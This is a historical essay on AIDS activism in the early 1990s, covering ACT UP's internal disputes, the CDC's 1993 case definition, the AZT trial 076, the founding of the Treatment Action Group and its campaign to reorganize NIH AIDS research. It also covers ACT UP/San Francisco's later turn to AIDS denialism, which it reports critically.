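After the December conference, members of the Women's Caucus proposed that ACT UP stop all face-to-face meetings with government officials for six months. Epstein says the Treatment and Data Committee reacted with "utter bewilderment and consternation." Mark Harrington still sounded incredulous about it several years later. They had fought for a seat at the table, he said, and now "there was a faction in ACT UP that didn't want us to claim it."

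The women had a better case than his reaction suggests. Officials had first agreed to see the treatment activists because hundreds of other people were willing to get arrested, and those people could reasonably expect a say in what the negotiators did. Most of them did not know there were negotiators, and Schulman recalls that nobody ever explained at a meeting that ACT UP had an inside and an outside strategy. David Barr later told her that one purpose of the 1988 protest at the FDA was to get officials to take his calls. She thinks the strategy was for the best at that point, but things might have ended differently if the members had known about it.

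A moratorium also offered some leverage. Fauci wanted the activists' advice and goodwill. As long as he could get both from the Treatment and Data Committee, he had less reason to deal with the Women's Caucus. If everyone in ACT UP had stopped talking to him at once, he might have had to offer the women something to get talks restarted.

But the moratorium's leverage was limited, because NIAID could have gone on meeting activists from outside ACT UP. Martin Delaney belonged to Project Inform, and the Community Constituency Group had members from many organizations. The moratorium would also have kept out the activists who knew most about trials and left the researchers with less informed critics.

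A six-month pause would also have come at a bad moment, because activists had only just won their places on the ACTG's committees. ACT UP's members would have missed about two rounds of quarterly meetings, and the researchers would have kept choosing trials without them. Six months was a long time for members who had the disease, though nobody could say that a pause would lead to deaths.

Barr's argument for talking rested on trust. *Storming Montréal's Palais de Congrès* (Barr, 2002) describes how activists and ACTG researchers had grown afraid of each other by 1990 and began talking only after personal gestures from Fauci and a few activists. Such trust depends on particular people and is easy to lose. If the activists had walked out months after getting in, the researchers who had opposed admitting them would have had good reason to say they had been right.

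Peter Staley came to think that protest was losing its effect. In Treatment Action Group's *Flying the Coop*, he says that in the winter of 1991–92, about a year after the women's conference, the public had begun to see each protest as just "another AIDS demonstration" and no longer stopped to learn what it was about. Meanwhile, the treatment activists could get a meeting with anyone they wanted, so they no longer needed demonstrations to gain access. Staley was speaking for his own group, however, and the Women's Caucus still needed demonstrations to get meetings.

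Personal conflict made compromise harder. Staley says that he and many others were suffering from "in-fighting and the personal attacks" in these years. In a later speech, which TAG published as *AIDS Activism as Religious Cult*, Harrington criticized the movement's utopian streak. Activists who thought like him believed the moratorium put the purity of the movement ahead of the drugs its members needed. The women could answer that they were being practical too, since they had tried meetings, telephone calls and sit-ins, and the sit-ins had worked best.

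The proposal also went against the way ACT UP normally handled disagreements. Schulman, who sympathizes with the women, credits much of the group's success to its habit of letting members do work that others opposed. Many members opposed giving clean needles to drug users, for example, but they let others do it. By that standard, the Women's Caucus should have fought its own campaign and let the Treatment and Data Committee keep meeting officials. The women could reply that negotiation was different, because officials were likely to take what the negotiators said as the view of all of ACT UP.

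A narrower rule might have dealt with most of the complaint. ACT UP could have required anyone who met officials to tell the Monday meeting beforehand, report back afterward and take someone from the Women's Caucus along. The treatment activists would have lost some time and privacy, but they could have kept meeting officials.

A majority at a Monday meeting could have adopted the moratorium, but Epstein mentions no vote between the proposal and the departure of TAG's founders. Whatever the members decided, the treatment activists did not stop dealing with officials for long, since Staley says their inside work was going better than ever within a year or so.

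### The new definition

The CDC's new definition of AIDS took effect on January 1, 1993, a month after Katrina Haslip died. It added invasive cervical cancer, tuberculosis of the lungs and repeated bouts of pneumonia to the list of illnesses. The definition also included anyone with HIV whose CD4 count was below 200, even if they felt well.

Smith expected the change to double the number of reported cases, and it did slightly more than that. The CDC counted about 103,500 new cases among adults and adolescents in 1993, compared with about 49,100 the year before. Reports rose by 151 percent among women and by 105 percent among men. The epidemic itself grew less than the number of reports, because doctors could now report all at once many people who had been ill, or had had very low CD4 counts, for some time.

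Most of the new cases qualified through the CD4 count, and only a small number through cervical cancer. The CDC had its own reason to use the count. Drugs to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia were delaying the illnesses on its old list, so it was missing people whose immune systems had collapsed. In 1991 it proposed adding the count alone. Activists objected that this would not help women whose doctors had never thought to test them for HIV, let alone count their T cells. The CDC then added the three illnesses. The activists' influence is therefore clearest in those illnesses, which added fewer cases than the count did.

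It still mattered to the women concerned. The Forward credits the campaign with making hundreds of thousands more people eligible for benefits and trials. This probably overstates the definition's effect, since trials had their own entry rules and Social Security did not change its disability criteria until mid-1993. Pelvic inflammatory disease and recurring yeast infections stayed off the list, and Smith wrote that thousands of people still could not get a diagnosis.

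The campaign shows that the Women's Caucus was right to put pressure on the CDC and right about the gap in its definition of AIDS. The Treatment and Data Committee could not have won this change through its own contacts, which were mainly at NIAID and the FDA. But the women combined protest with a lawsuit and technical arguments, some of which they made to officials face to face. Their success is evidence for using protest and negotiation together, but not for a moratorium, because they won while other activists were still meeting the government.

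### What trial 076 found

Trial 076 began enrolling women in April 1991. In February 1994, after a first look at the results, researchers stopped recruiting because so many fewer babies had HIV in the AZT group than in the placebo group. Of the 363 babies whose HIV status was known by then, 40 of the 183 in the placebo group and 13 of the 180 in the AZT group were infected. Allowing for babies whom doctors had not yet followed for the full 18 months, the researchers estimated that 25.5 percent of babies in the placebo group and 8.3 percent in the AZT group would be infected.

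This was the first proof that a drug could prevent mothers from passing HIV to their babies, and by August the Public Health Service was recommending the treatment. About 7,000 women with HIV were giving birth in the United States each year. If all of them had taken AZT and it had worked as well as in the trial, about 1,200 fewer babies would have been infected annually. Canceling the trial in 1991 could have delayed that benefit by years, unless another study had produced the same result as quickly.

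The result refutes the charge of bad science. It also supports the African-American women who had defended the study, since the question was worth asking and their communities gained the most from the answer. But the activists could not have known the result in advance, and some of their ethical objections do not depend on it. Of every 100 babies whose mothers took AZT, about 17 escaped infection because of the drug and 8 caught HIV anyway. The other 75 would not have been infected even without it. The babies had few serious side effects at first, apart from a mild anemia that went away, but in 1994 nobody knew whether the drug would harm them later in life.

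The trial did not test whether AZT helped the mothers over the long term. After giving birth, a woman who had taken it during pregnancy still had to decide whether to keep taking it for her own health.

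## The splits in San Francisco and New York

San Francisco's treatment activists broke with their ACT UP chapter in September 1990, 16 months before TAG's founders left the one in New York. In both cities, the activists who left wanted to concentrate on research and drugs and were tired of fighting other members. But the San Francisco activists built another open ACT UP chapter, while the New Yorkers formed a small, closed group. The original San Francisco chapter later denied that HIV causes AIDS.

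### San Francisco, 1990

The quarrel in San Francisco followed a period of rapid growth. During the international AIDS conference in June 1990, ACT UP/San Francisco brought hundreds of people into the streets for a week of demonstrations, and many of them joined the chapter. James (1990), in *AIDS Treatment News #112*, reported that membership had tripled since the conference, to 200. The Bay Area Reporter, a local gay newspaper, has since reported meetings of more than 300 people.

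The chapter worked by consensus, so one person could block a decision that everyone else supported. This assured minorities that the others would have to listen to them. But 200 people with very different views could agree on little, and they spent more and more time on procedure and infighting. Some members wanted to allow decisions by an 80 percent vote, but that change also required consensus, and several people blocked it.

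On September 13, about a third of the members left and formed ACT UP/Golden Gate, which made decisions by a two-thirds vote. *ACT-UP Golden Gate Records*, an archive guide from the University of California, San Francisco, dates the decisive meeting to September 14, but that was a Friday, and the chapter met on Thursdays.

The members also disagreed about what ACT UP was for. According to Epstein, those who left were mostly gay white men with HIV, whose goal was "drugs into bodies." Many of the women and people of color wanted the chapter to confront class inequality in health care, along with racism, sexism and homophobia in medicine and in society. They thought the men were privileged and cared only about their own problems. The men thought their critics were making utopian speeches while they themselves were trying to save lives. James adds that the members who dealt with government agencies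 and drug companies wanted the group's support for that work.

An 80 percent rule would probably not have settled this. It would have stopped a few individuals from blocking the chapter's decisions, but any faction with more than a fifth of the members could still have done so. The third who left were a large enough group, and their opponents may have been too.

The two groups' aims still overlapped. In its statement of purpose, from about 1991, Golden Gate promised to "revolutionize the health care delivery system" as well as to reform research, and it later campaigned for access to an experimental breast cancer drug. ACT UP/San Francisco, for its part, still wanted treatments. At first the groups got on well. They met on different nights so that people could belong to both, and they supported each other's next demonstrations. A youth caucus became a committee of both groups. Many people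 thought the division would do some good.

Epstein writes that similar splits soon followed in Chicago and Portland. Deborah Gould, a sociologist who had belonged to ACT UP/Chicago, disagreed about Chicago in Windy City Times' *Talking to Debbie Gould about the demise of ACT UP Chicago* (2001). She recalled two men leaving separately to start their own groups. One, Dan Don, had AIDS and felt that the chapter had strayed from AIDS issues, so he founded a group open only to people with HIV. His complaint resembled the one in San Francisco, but Gould did not remember anyone leaving with him.

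### How ACT UP/San Francisco came to deny that HIV causes AIDS

After the split, deaths and burnout shrank ACT UP/San Francisco, and for some years it did little. *The Boys in the Band*, POZ's 2000 profile of the chapter, describes how two newcomers, Michael Bellefountaine and David Pasquarelli, took it over. They had belonged to ACT UP/Tampa Bay and moved from Florida in December 1993. The following month they tried to attend a meeting of ACT UP/Golden Gate, but it had closed for Christmas. They left nasty messages on its answering machine and joined ACT UP/San Francisco instead. Kate Krauss, who had worked with both chapters, said of ACT UP/San Francisco that the two men "polished it off" and screamed at dying members for not doing enough.

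When Pasquarelli and Bellefountaine arrived, they worked for the usual goals of a cure and safer sex, and were not yet denialists. Then both tested positive for HIV, and Bellefountaine developed night sweats and nerve problems. The chapter was already promoting alternative treatments and protesting against AZT. A friend told them to look at *Inventing the AIDS Virus*, by the molecular biologist Peter Duesberg, because it mentioned those protests favorably, but advised them not to read the rest. They read the whole book, which blamed AIDS on recreational drugs and on the drugs that doctors gave for HIV. "It was the only thing that gave me hope," Pasquarelli said.

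Accounts differ on when the chapter began to reject the scientific consensus. San Francisco Public Library's *Survive AIDS--ACT UP/Golden Gate Records* (2025) gives 1994, but POZ and the Bay Area Reporter both point to 1995. The later date is more likely, because POZ interviewed the men and connected the change to their test results. The chapter's earlier hostility to AZT may explain the library's date. Duesberg's book is dated 1996, so the change probably took some time.

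The chapter later urged people not to get tested or take HIV drugs, and it lobbied Congress to end federal AIDS funding. At the 1996 international conference, its members drenched Paul Volberding and another AZT researcher with fake blood, and later that year they dumped cat litter and feces on the director of the San Francisco AIDS Foundation. In April 2000 they stormed a forum on interrupting treatment, and an employee of Project Inform said Pasquarelli pushed her and injured her knee, which he denied. In POZ's *Arch Enemies*, Martin Delaney called the attackers "clowns" and "bullies," and he feared that one of them might use a weapon.

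By then the chapter needed few members. Only 16 people were at the meeting POZ attended in 2000, but the group sold medical marijuana to about 1,300 regular customers, and a donor who also supported Duesberg had financed its $800,000 building. It also had the ACT UP name, which Golden Gate gave up in February 2000, becoming Survive AIDS so that the public could tell the two groups apart. Wohlfeiler, Lew and Wilson wrote in the *San Francisco Chronicle* that the "renegade group" had nothing to do with the original ACT UP (*Enough of ACT UP S.F. Acting Out*, 2000). Pasquarelli died of AIDS-related complications in March 2004, aged 36, according to The Advocate (*San Francisco AIDS denialist David Pasquarelli dies*, 2004).

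The split probably made it easier for two determined newcomers to take over a well-known organization, because few people were left to resist them. The members who knew most about drug trials and were best able to answer Duesberg had left. People interested in alternative treatments mostly stayed with the old chapter, where suspicion of AZT was common.

But the split did not make this outcome likely. The two men arrived more than three years later, and by then deaths and burnout had also weakened the chapter. They might have joined Golden Gate if it had been open that night. ACT UP New York also lost many of its leading treatment experts, and Epstein reports that supporters of alternative treatments felt more at home there than in TAG. Yet in 2000 POZ still counted the New York group as a "traditional" chapter rather than a denialist one.

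### The Treatment Action Guerrillas

TAG began in 1991 as the Treatment Action Guerrillas, an affinity group within ACT UP/New York. That September its members put a giant condom over the Virginia home of Jesse Helms, a Republican senator who had led opposition to AIDS programs. They first made sure Helms was out, and Peter Staley explains in The Advocate's *Why ACT UP Mattered* that they did not want to go to prison for life "for giving a senator a heart attack."

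The protest got a lot of news coverage. Staley later wrote that Helms never proposed or passed another "life-threatening AIDS amendment." Even if that is true, the condom may not have been the reason, and Helms kept complaining about "radical homosexuals."

The group left ACT UP in January 1992 and became the Treatment Action Group, keeping its initials. Sources give different dates for its founding because it began as an affinity group in 1991, before it became an independent organization. Kurth (1998), in *Marked Man*, puts the break with ACT UP in 1991, while amfAR's *Awards of Courage* says Staley founded TAG in 1992.

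The Treatment Action Group's own chronology, *TAG at Ten*, dates the split to January 22. But *Newsday* published an article about the new group that same day, headlined "AIDS Hit Squad Seeks More Than Attention," so the members had presumably decided to leave earlier.

Harrington (2002), in *Annals of Crisis*, recalls that about a dozen treatment activists left ACT UP, whose meetings had once drawn 900 people. They were few, but they included several of the members who knew the most about trials and had the best contacts in government. Staley was still speaking for ACT UP at a press conference in June, so the break was not complete.

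### A closed group and an open floor

Anyone could attend ACT UP's Monday meetings, but TAG's membership was closed, so its members did not have to explain a trial to several hundred people before acting, and a hostile majority could not tell them to stop. They could also spend whole meetings on science, and during 1992 they met monthly just to discuss how HIV causes disease.

TAG stayed small. In 1995 it decided to hire two more full-time staff members. Harrington was working from the living room of his apartment when he won a $246,000 MacArthur Foundation grant in 1997, according to Blanchard's *A genius for activism*. The group raised money from benefits and foundations, including a grant awarded in 1998 that provided $100,000 a year for three years. By then it had become a more conventional nonprofit, since its board had decided in February 1997 to move away from having members.

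The disadvantage was that TAG answered to fewer people. According to Epstein, leading treatment activists had become less accountable to the wider movement by 1992, though they were still sharing what they knew through newsletters and the gay press. Before the split, an ACT UP member who disliked what Harrington told NIAID could raise it at the Monday night meeting, but afterward that member could only complain, without a vote.

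Golden Gate shows that treatment activists did not have to limit who could join. Volunteers ran the group, which held weekly meetings and gave newcomers an information packet. Committees did much of the work. From 1994 to 2002, more than 20 members and allies, none of them professional journalists, wrote nearly 300 newspaper columns, mostly about treatment and research. The Bay Area Reporter article describing this work is naturally favorable, since its author, Stephen LeBlanc, is a former member who coordinated the columns. But the columns themselves are good evidence that an open group could do technical work for years. However, Golden Gate started with fewer than 100 people, and its method might not have worked in a meeting of 900.

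### TAG's protests

On January 27, 1992, five days after the *Newsday* article, eight TAG members chained themselves to trucks at the entrance to Astra Pharmaceuticals in Westborough, Massachusetts. They were protesting the price of foscarnet, a drug for CMV, the infection that was blinding many people with AIDS. The television program *60 Minutes* covered the protest the following week.

Early on, the group also targeted Dai-Ichi for its slow development of a drug for Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer common in people with AIDS, and Hoffmann-La Roche for refusing to provide ddC through an expanded access program. In January 1993 members of TAG and ACT UP disrupted a meeting Roche held for activists, and the police arrested two people. The next month members of both groups chained themselves to gates and trucks at Roche's site in Nutley, New Jersey.

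Treatment Action Group's *Once We Were Warriors* dates the Nutley protest to February 1992, but also places it eight days before a Senate debate held in 1993. The later year must be right, so the two groups were still getting arrested together a year after the split.

TAG came to rely less on protest, but a rejection of protest was not why it left ACT UP. Harrington thought protests were already losing the effect they had in ACT UP's early days. After 1993, TAG's chronology lists few protests among the meetings, reports and drug approvals. One of the last was a 1997 demonstration against the American Heart Association, which was lobbying for research money by comparing spending on different diseases.

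### Money from drug companies

While TAG was protesting against some drug companies, Staley was asking others to pay for community-based trials like those that had tested inhaled pentamidine. On February 24, 1992, a month after TAG left, ACT UP members debated whether he was colluding with the companies. He was an unlikely suspect because in 1989 he had joined activists who invaded Burroughs Wellcome's offices and chained themselves to a radiator to protest the price of AZT.

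*Money Changes Everything* (Farber 1992), a *Spin* article hostile to AZT, reports that a majority of ACT UP's members voted for the fundraising campaign. Staley said ACT UP contacted 50 companies and hoped to raise $5 million that year. On June 30 Burroughs Wellcome announced that it would give $1 million to the American Foundation for AIDS Research (AmFAR), which supported a network of community trials.

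Staley spoke for ACT UP at the announcement, although he had founded TAG and sat on AmFAR's board. He therefore used one organization's reputation to get money for another that he helped run. There is no sign that he gained personally, but members had reason to ask which group he was representing.

Bill Dobbs, a longtime member, said Staley had used ACT UP "as a club to beat the drug companies with." Dobbs thought that the deal would make it harder for ACT UP to act as a watchdog and that many members had not understood what they were voting for. Staley answered that "a million dollars for AIDS research is a million dollars for AIDS research." He also said he would take money from the devil to save his own life and his friends'.

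The $1 million did not go to the activist groups, but some of them took smaller sums directly. Burroughs Wellcome gave $10,000 to TAG and $2,000 to Golden Gate. Project Inform got $150,000 for computers. Test Positive Aware Network, a Chicago group, received $350,000, half its budget. Delaney said it was "entirely appropriate" to seek money from companies that had profited from the epidemic, and that his group would keep criticizing them.

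Farber suspected that groups dependent on this money would soften their criticism of AZT, but the evidence for this is limited. Project Inform was already recommending early treatment with AZT in 1989, three years before it got the money for computers, so the grant cannot explain that view. TAG's conduct also weakens her case. In August 1994 Harrington publicly opposed early treatment, which Burroughs Wellcome had promoted heavily, and compared it to burning your last candle at noon. By then a large European trial had found no lasting benefit from early AZT, which made his position easier to take than it would have been in 1992, but it was still not what the company wanted.

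A company can also gain influence by helping groups that already agree with it. Project Inform's new computers, for instance, could help it reach more patients with advice that Burroughs Wellcome liked. Companies could also choose which activists they talked to. In April 1998 activists asked Glaxo Wellcome, as the company had become, to discuss early access to a new drug. *In the Hot Seat* (Gilden, 1998) reports that the company hand-picked the participants and flew seven of them to North Carolina at its own expense, while excluding ACT UP members from both coasts. Golden Gate was among those left out, despite its years of treatment work.

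The gifts also damaged the groups' reputations. Epstein describes a leaflet, signed "ACT UP/Underground," that accused Project Inform of delivering its community into "nucleoside slavery," meaning dependence on AZT and related drugs. Opponents of AZT had attacked these groups before, but the money made the accusation of bias easier to believe.

### Why the treatment activists left

The two splits differed in size and in the rules of the chapters where they happened.

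| | San Francisco | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Date | September 1990 | January 1992 |
| Who left | About a third of 200 members | About a dozen treatment activists |
| How the old chapter decided | Consensus | Majority vote |
| Main quarrel | Consensus, and whether to put treatment first | Infighting, including over contact with officials |
| What they formed | An open chapter that voted | A small, closed group |
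| How long it lasted | Until late 2002 | Still active in 2026 |

Sarah Schulman and Maxine Wolfe emphasize members' unequal access to officials, which depended partly on sex, race and class. Their account fits San Francisco fairly well, since those who left were mostly white gay men, while many women and people of color stayed.

That description fits New York less well, because the Treatment Action Group (TAG) was clearly not just a group of white men. TAG names 17 of its cofounders, including five women and Moisés Agosto, who had translated treatment information into Spanish. The list is longer than Harrington's count of a dozen and may include people who joined slightly later.

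Unequal access also explains the anger inside ACT UP better than it explains why some members left, because those who left had the access. They complained about the anger. Treatment Action Group recalls that by 1991 they seemed to be spending more time fighting other members than fighting AIDS. Some members had proposed a six-month halt to meetings with officials, and some wanted to stop trials 076 and 175 instead of improving them.

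The two sides therefore disagreed about research as well as who got to meet Fauci. Trial 175 later showed that people who had never taken AZT did better on AZT combined with ddI or ddC than on AZT alone.

Grief and despair also played a part, as Gould has argued in her work on ACT UP. In late 1991 a new class of HIV drugs failed, and a headline in the *San Francisco Examiner* called activists "despondent." Staley told the paper that he, the basketball player Magic Johnson and a million other infected Americans were going to die. Many of TAG's founders had HIV, and one, Scott Slutsky, died in May 1992. Harrington writes that most of them expected to die before long. People who expected this had good reason not to spend their remaining time quarreling at meetings.

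Despair explains the San Francisco split less well. That chapter split three months after its greatest success, while it was growing quickly and more than a year before the new drugs failed. Despair also does not explain why TAG's founders took on more research work instead of giving up.

David Barr blamed the way ACT UP was run. "We were running a participatory democracy with nine hundred people in the room," he said, and "you can only do it for so long." In San Francisco, the decision rule was the immediate cause of the split. But New York had majority voting, roughly what the San Francisco activists wanted, and its treatment activists left anyway. For years, the Monday meeting had not stopped them from studying trials or negotiating, and it supported Staley's fundraising campaign even though many members disliked it. The treatment activists feared that a majority might stop them from working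 with officials.

Another explanation is that the experts and the other members no longer understood each other's work. Gilbert Elbaz, who studied ACT UP/New York, called the two groups "lay experts" and "lay lay" activists. The same gap existed within the Treatment and Data Committee. An activist who stayed in ACT UP recalled meetings in about 1990 at which a few leaders talked to each other in acronyms and complained of overwork, while 20 or 30 people sat silently at the back, "waiting for a revelation." The leaders needed help but had not found a good way to train the people who were there to give it.

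Epstein thinks this gap made the other conflicts harder to resolve. In 1988 the same person could block a doorway one day and discuss a clinical trial the next. As the discussions became more technical, fewer people could do both, and those who attended the meetings learned things the rest never encountered. Differences in education, class, race and sex affected who became an expert, so the knowledge gap partly reproduced the inequality that Schulman and Wolfe describe.

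The gap had existed for years without breaking up the chapter. By 1992, however, the experts could leave without losing their influence, because they had seats on government committees and knew the officials personally. On February 19, less than a month after the split became public, Harrington took Delaney's place on one of the ACTG's committees.

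## What TAG and ACT UP did after the split

Within 17 months of leaving ACT UP, TAG's members had persuaded Congress to reorganize AIDS research across NIH. ACT UP/New York lost many members to AIDS in these years. Its protests shifted from drug trials toward political funerals, city budgets and needle exchange, and later toward drug prices in poor countries.

### The review of AIDS research at NIH

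By 1992 activists had changed how the government tested and approved AIDS drugs, but the drugs were disappointing. In *AIDS Research at the NIH*, Gonsalves and Harrington (1992) asked what the point of faster approval was if it only replaced AZT with other "mediocre, toxic, expensive" drugs of the same kind. They thought better treatments would depend on learning how HIV destroyed the immune system. That was a question for laboratory scientists, but the activists' committee seats were at the ACTG, which ran clinical trials.

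Derek Link, another TAG member, suggested reviewing everything NIH spent on AIDS. On February 25, 1992, he, Gonsalves and Harrington met the deputy director of NIH's Office of AIDS Research, which coordinated the agency's AIDS work. The office's staff helped them get a 750-page list of awards and two boxes of abstracts, covering 2,625 grants and contracts from the 1991 fiscal year. Gonsalves and Harrington finished their report by July 20, averaging about 18 abstracts a day. They did some of the work on a buyers club's computers.

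An abstract describes what a scientist plans to do, not how well the work goes, and the two men conceded that many weak programs probably looked good on paper. They also admitted that most activists lacked the "lived experience" of basic research that they had of trials, and so could only hope to be "catalysts" for better-coordinated science and "agitators" for more money. Much of their report is therefore about organization and budgets, which outsiders could judge from documents.

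They found that 18 institutes, centers and divisions ran separate AIDS programs, and that nobody could make them cooperate. Fauci directed the Office of AIDS Research as well as NIAID, but he controlled only NIAID's half of the money. When the office suggested how much the National Library of Medicine and the nursing research center should spend on AIDS, both refused. The committees that scored grant applications judged each one on its scientific merit, without considering which questions nobody was studying.

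The budget was also shrinking in real terms. The institutes' directors had asked for $1.33 billion for AIDS in the 1993 fiscal year. Fauci cut this to about $1.2 billion, and officials above him kept cutting until President Bush asked Congress for $873 million. This was 3.8 percent more than the year before, but the government expected research costs to rise by 5.1 percent.

Gonsalves and Harrington wanted Congress to double NIH's whole budget to $16 billion, with a separate line for AIDS research. They also wanted the Office of AIDS Research to have the power to move AIDS money between institutes. Fauci ran both the office and an institute, and he would have to give up one of these jobs because it would be unfair to let the head of one institute take money from the others.

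TAG's complaint about basic research had independent support. The National Academies' *The AIDS Research Program of the National Institutes of Health* (1991) found that basic research's share of NIH's AIDS spending fell from about 43 percent in 1983 to 31 percent in 1990. Spending on basic research still rose over that period, from about $9 million to $230 million, but spending on trials and drug development grew faster. In 1992 NIAID halved its pool of basic AIDS grants, partly to pay for renewing the ACTG, so the trials network activists had fought to join was competing for money with the research TAG now wanted.

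The report's scientific advice has held up less well than its advice on organization. It favored treatments aimed at the immune system, including drugs to block cytokines, the chemical signals immune cells send each other. It dismissed further relatives of AZT, including d4T and 3TC, as products that would mainly benefit drug companies. These were poor drugs on their own but proved valuable in combination with a new class, the protease inhibitors, which block another enzyme HIV needs. In August 1996 Harrington started taking d4T and 3TC with the protease inhibitor indinavir. According to Treatment Action Group's chronology, his CD4 count rose from 152 to 617 in eight months, and the virus in his blood fell from 196,000 to under 400 on the standard test.

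Gonsalves and Harrington presented the report at the international AIDS conference in Amsterdam that July. The organizers had moved the meeting there from Boston because the United States did not admit foreigners with HIV. The *New York Times* put the story on its front page, and Harrington debated Fauci on American television. In a lecture at the conference, Harrington showed slides of his own infected lymph node. Few researchers at the time were looking for HIV in lymph tissue, which is harder to sample than blood. Patients willing to undergo a biopsy, like trial volunteers, had something laboratory scientists needed, although one man's tissue could not establish how the disease worked.

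### The fight over the Office of AIDS Research

TAG spent the rest of the summer and autumn looking for AIDS researchers who would support the reform. It also met the NIH director, Bernadine Healy, and the heads of the institutes, who generally opposed any plan that would let someone else evaluate their programs. The activists did better in Congress after Bill Clinton won the presidency in November. Within five weeks of the election they had met aides to Representative Henry Waxman and Senator Edward Kennedy.

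On January 21, 1993, the day after Clinton's inauguration, Kennedy introduced an NIH bill that included TAG's recommendations. The institutes' directors proposed studying the changes for a year instead. Clinton's health secretary, Donna Shalala, endorsed the bill. At a House hearing, the AIDS researchers Mathilde Krim, David Ho and Art Ammann spoke for the reform, and three representatives of professional societies spoke against it. The Senate passed the bill 93 to 4, and the House passed its version 290 to 130.

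Clinton signed the NIH Revitalization Act, which adopted TAG's plan, on June 10. The bill covered NIH as a whole, so the votes do not measure support for TAG's plan alone. It also included an amendment barring immigrants with HIV, which strengthened the policy that had caused the conference to move to Amsterdam.

Others besides TAG also asked for change. The NIH Office of AIDS Research's *OAR History* credits scientists, legislators and community representatives with seeing that the office needed more authority. They wanted it to work as an "Institute without walls," because creating an actual AIDS institute would have disrupted research already under way.

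U.S. Congress' *Public Law 103-43* (1993) gave the office power to:

- write a binding plan for all of NIH's AIDS research, with priorities and target dates
- send the President a budget estimate that neither the health secretary nor the NIH director could change
- receive all of NIH's AIDS money, once the plan had been in effect for a year, and divide it among the institutes
- spend from an emergency fund, for which Congress authorized $100 million a year until 1996

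The institutes still approved individual projects. The right to send a budget straight to the President also did not guarantee protection from cuts. The National Cancer Institute already had this right, and Gonsalves and Harrington had noted that Bush cut its 1993 request as heavily as any other.

The office's most important power was control of the money, which it soon lost for a time. In 1994 the immunologist William Paul became its first full-time director. Republicans took over Congress the next January, and that summer the House Appropriations Committee voted to give AIDS funds directly to the institutes again, as The Scientist reported. Fauci had been working behind the scenes against the office's consolidated budget. Treatment Action Group's *washington woes* complains that he now attacked it in public, contradicting the new NIH director, Harold Varmus.

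The opponents could make a serious argument that a central office can choose the wrong priorities for everyone at once, and that discoveries useful against AIDS may come from research nobody has labeled as AIDS research. TAG's poor opinion of d4T and 3TC shows how easily informed people can misjudge what will work. But the institutes had shown little sign of coordinating their programs voluntarily.

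The office lost control of the funds for the 1996 fiscal year. TAG and its allies then targeted John Porter, the Illinois congressman who chaired the subcommittee responsible. They held press conferences in Chicago and other cities, advertised in a newspaper in his district and asked scientists to write to their representatives. The actress Sharon Stone criticized the House at an event in New York.

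In the autumn of 1996 a compromise restored the office's authority over the budget and let it move up to 3 percent of NIH's AIDS money, about $45 million, between institutes during the year. This account comes from Treatment Action Group's *Broad, Brilliantly Coordinated Offensive Brings Sneaky Concession From Illinois’ Rep. Porter*, whose title praises TAG's role. It also credits the White House and Senator Arlen Specter, a Republican who held out for the office in the final negotiations.

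The reform's clearest result was an outside review of the whole program. Arnold Levine of Princeton University led it for the office's advisory council, with a panel that included Nobel laureates, drug company executives and representatives of people with HIV. The panel's 40-page report in March 1996 was a plan to strengthen good programs and eliminate inadequate ones, according to ScienceBlog (1996). Harrington served on the panel and wrote the introduction. He had worked on a rougher review four years earlier, using boxes of abstracts.

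The reform is harder to connect with better treatment. Companies were developing protease inhibitors by 1992, before the office had its new powers, so the office doesn't deserve credit for the drugs that transformed treatment in 1996. TAG points out that NIH's AIDS budget tripled in ten years, from $800 million to $2.4 billion. The increase probably owed more to Congress's general support for medical research than to the office, since NIH's total budget nearly tripled too and AIDS research remained about a tenth of it.

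The campaign weakens the charge that the treatment activists had become too close to officials to challenge them. Critics of a movement's insiders often fear such co-optation, in which an institution takes in its opponents and softens their demands. But two years after Fauci opened the ACTG to activists, TAG was trying to take away one of his jobs and put his institute's AIDS budget under someone else's control. Their relationship survived, and TAG gave him an award in December 2000.

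### ACT UP/New York after 1992

ACT UP held its first political funeral in Washington on October 11, 1992. Marchers walked from the Capitol to the White House and scattered loved ones' ashes on its lawn. Three weeks later, on the eve of the election, activists carried the body of a member, Mark Lowe Fisher, through Manhattan to Bush's campaign headquarters. In July 1993 they took Tim Bailey's body to the Capitol. ACT UP members David Kirschenbaum and Jon Greenberg died on consecutive days that month, and Chris DeBlasio, who had left with TAG, died the following week.

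People could understand these funerals without knowing anything about clinical trials. The same was true of much of ACT UP's other work in the 1990s, because it concerned services and money. Members had been exchanging clean needles for used ones in Manhattan since March 1990 to stop HIV spreading among people who injected drugs. Others had started Housing Works, a separate organization that houses people with HIV. Like TAG, Housing Works drew experienced people into a group with a narrower purpose, but there was no comparable public quarrel.

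In April 1995 ACT UP joined a citywide protest against Mayor Rudolph Giuliani's budget cuts and blocked the entrance to the Queens-Midtown Tunnel. In June 1996 members of ACT UP and Housing Works occupied the office of Joseph Bruno, the state Senate majority leader, who opposed restoring money to a program that paid for AIDS drugs for people who could not afford them. Police arrested seven people, and within weeks the governor reached a deal with Bruno to restore the funds. The timing suggests that the protest helped, though the source for both events is ACT UP's own chronology.

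A longer campaign to make Clinton lift a ban on federal money for needle exchange failed. From June 1997 ACT UP interrupted his speeches and helped bring more than 1,000 people to a march on his birthday celebration in Manhattan. In April 1998 Shalala announced that the scientific evidence supported needle exchange but that, at Clinton's direction, the ban would stay. That July ten activists chained themselves inside the office of his AIDS policy coordinator, but Clinton kept the ban. The activists had already won the scientific argument and the remaining obstacle was political, so more expertise would not have helped them much.

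By then combination treatment was saving lives in rich countries, but few people in Africa could get it. In January 1999 ACT UP/New York and Alan Berkman, an AIDS doctor, convened the first meeting of a coalition, later named Health GAP, that campaigned for access to HIV drugs in poor countries. South Africa had passed a law allowing cheaper generic versions, and drug companies were suing to stop it. The Clinton administration was also threatening trade sanctions, and Vice President Al Gore played a leading part in the threats.

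Activists disrupted the opening events of Gore's presidential campaign that summer, and in August they chained themselves together at his office building. ACT UP says the protests changed his mind. This is plausible, because a candidate introducing himself to voters had more to lose from hecklers than Clinton did in his second term.

### Why ACT UP shrank

The size of ACT UP's protests is a rough measure of its decline from the years when 900 people could come to a Monday meeting. About 4,500 people joined a demonstration against the Catholic Church's AIDS and abortion policies in December 1989. In December 1995, ACT UP and two partners brought 100 people to a White House conference on AIDS. "Hundreds" came to Wall Street for the group's tenth anniversary in 1997, and the larger march on Clinton's party that year depended on a coalition. Some protests were small by design, but ACT UP could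 clearly no longer draw large crowds by itself.

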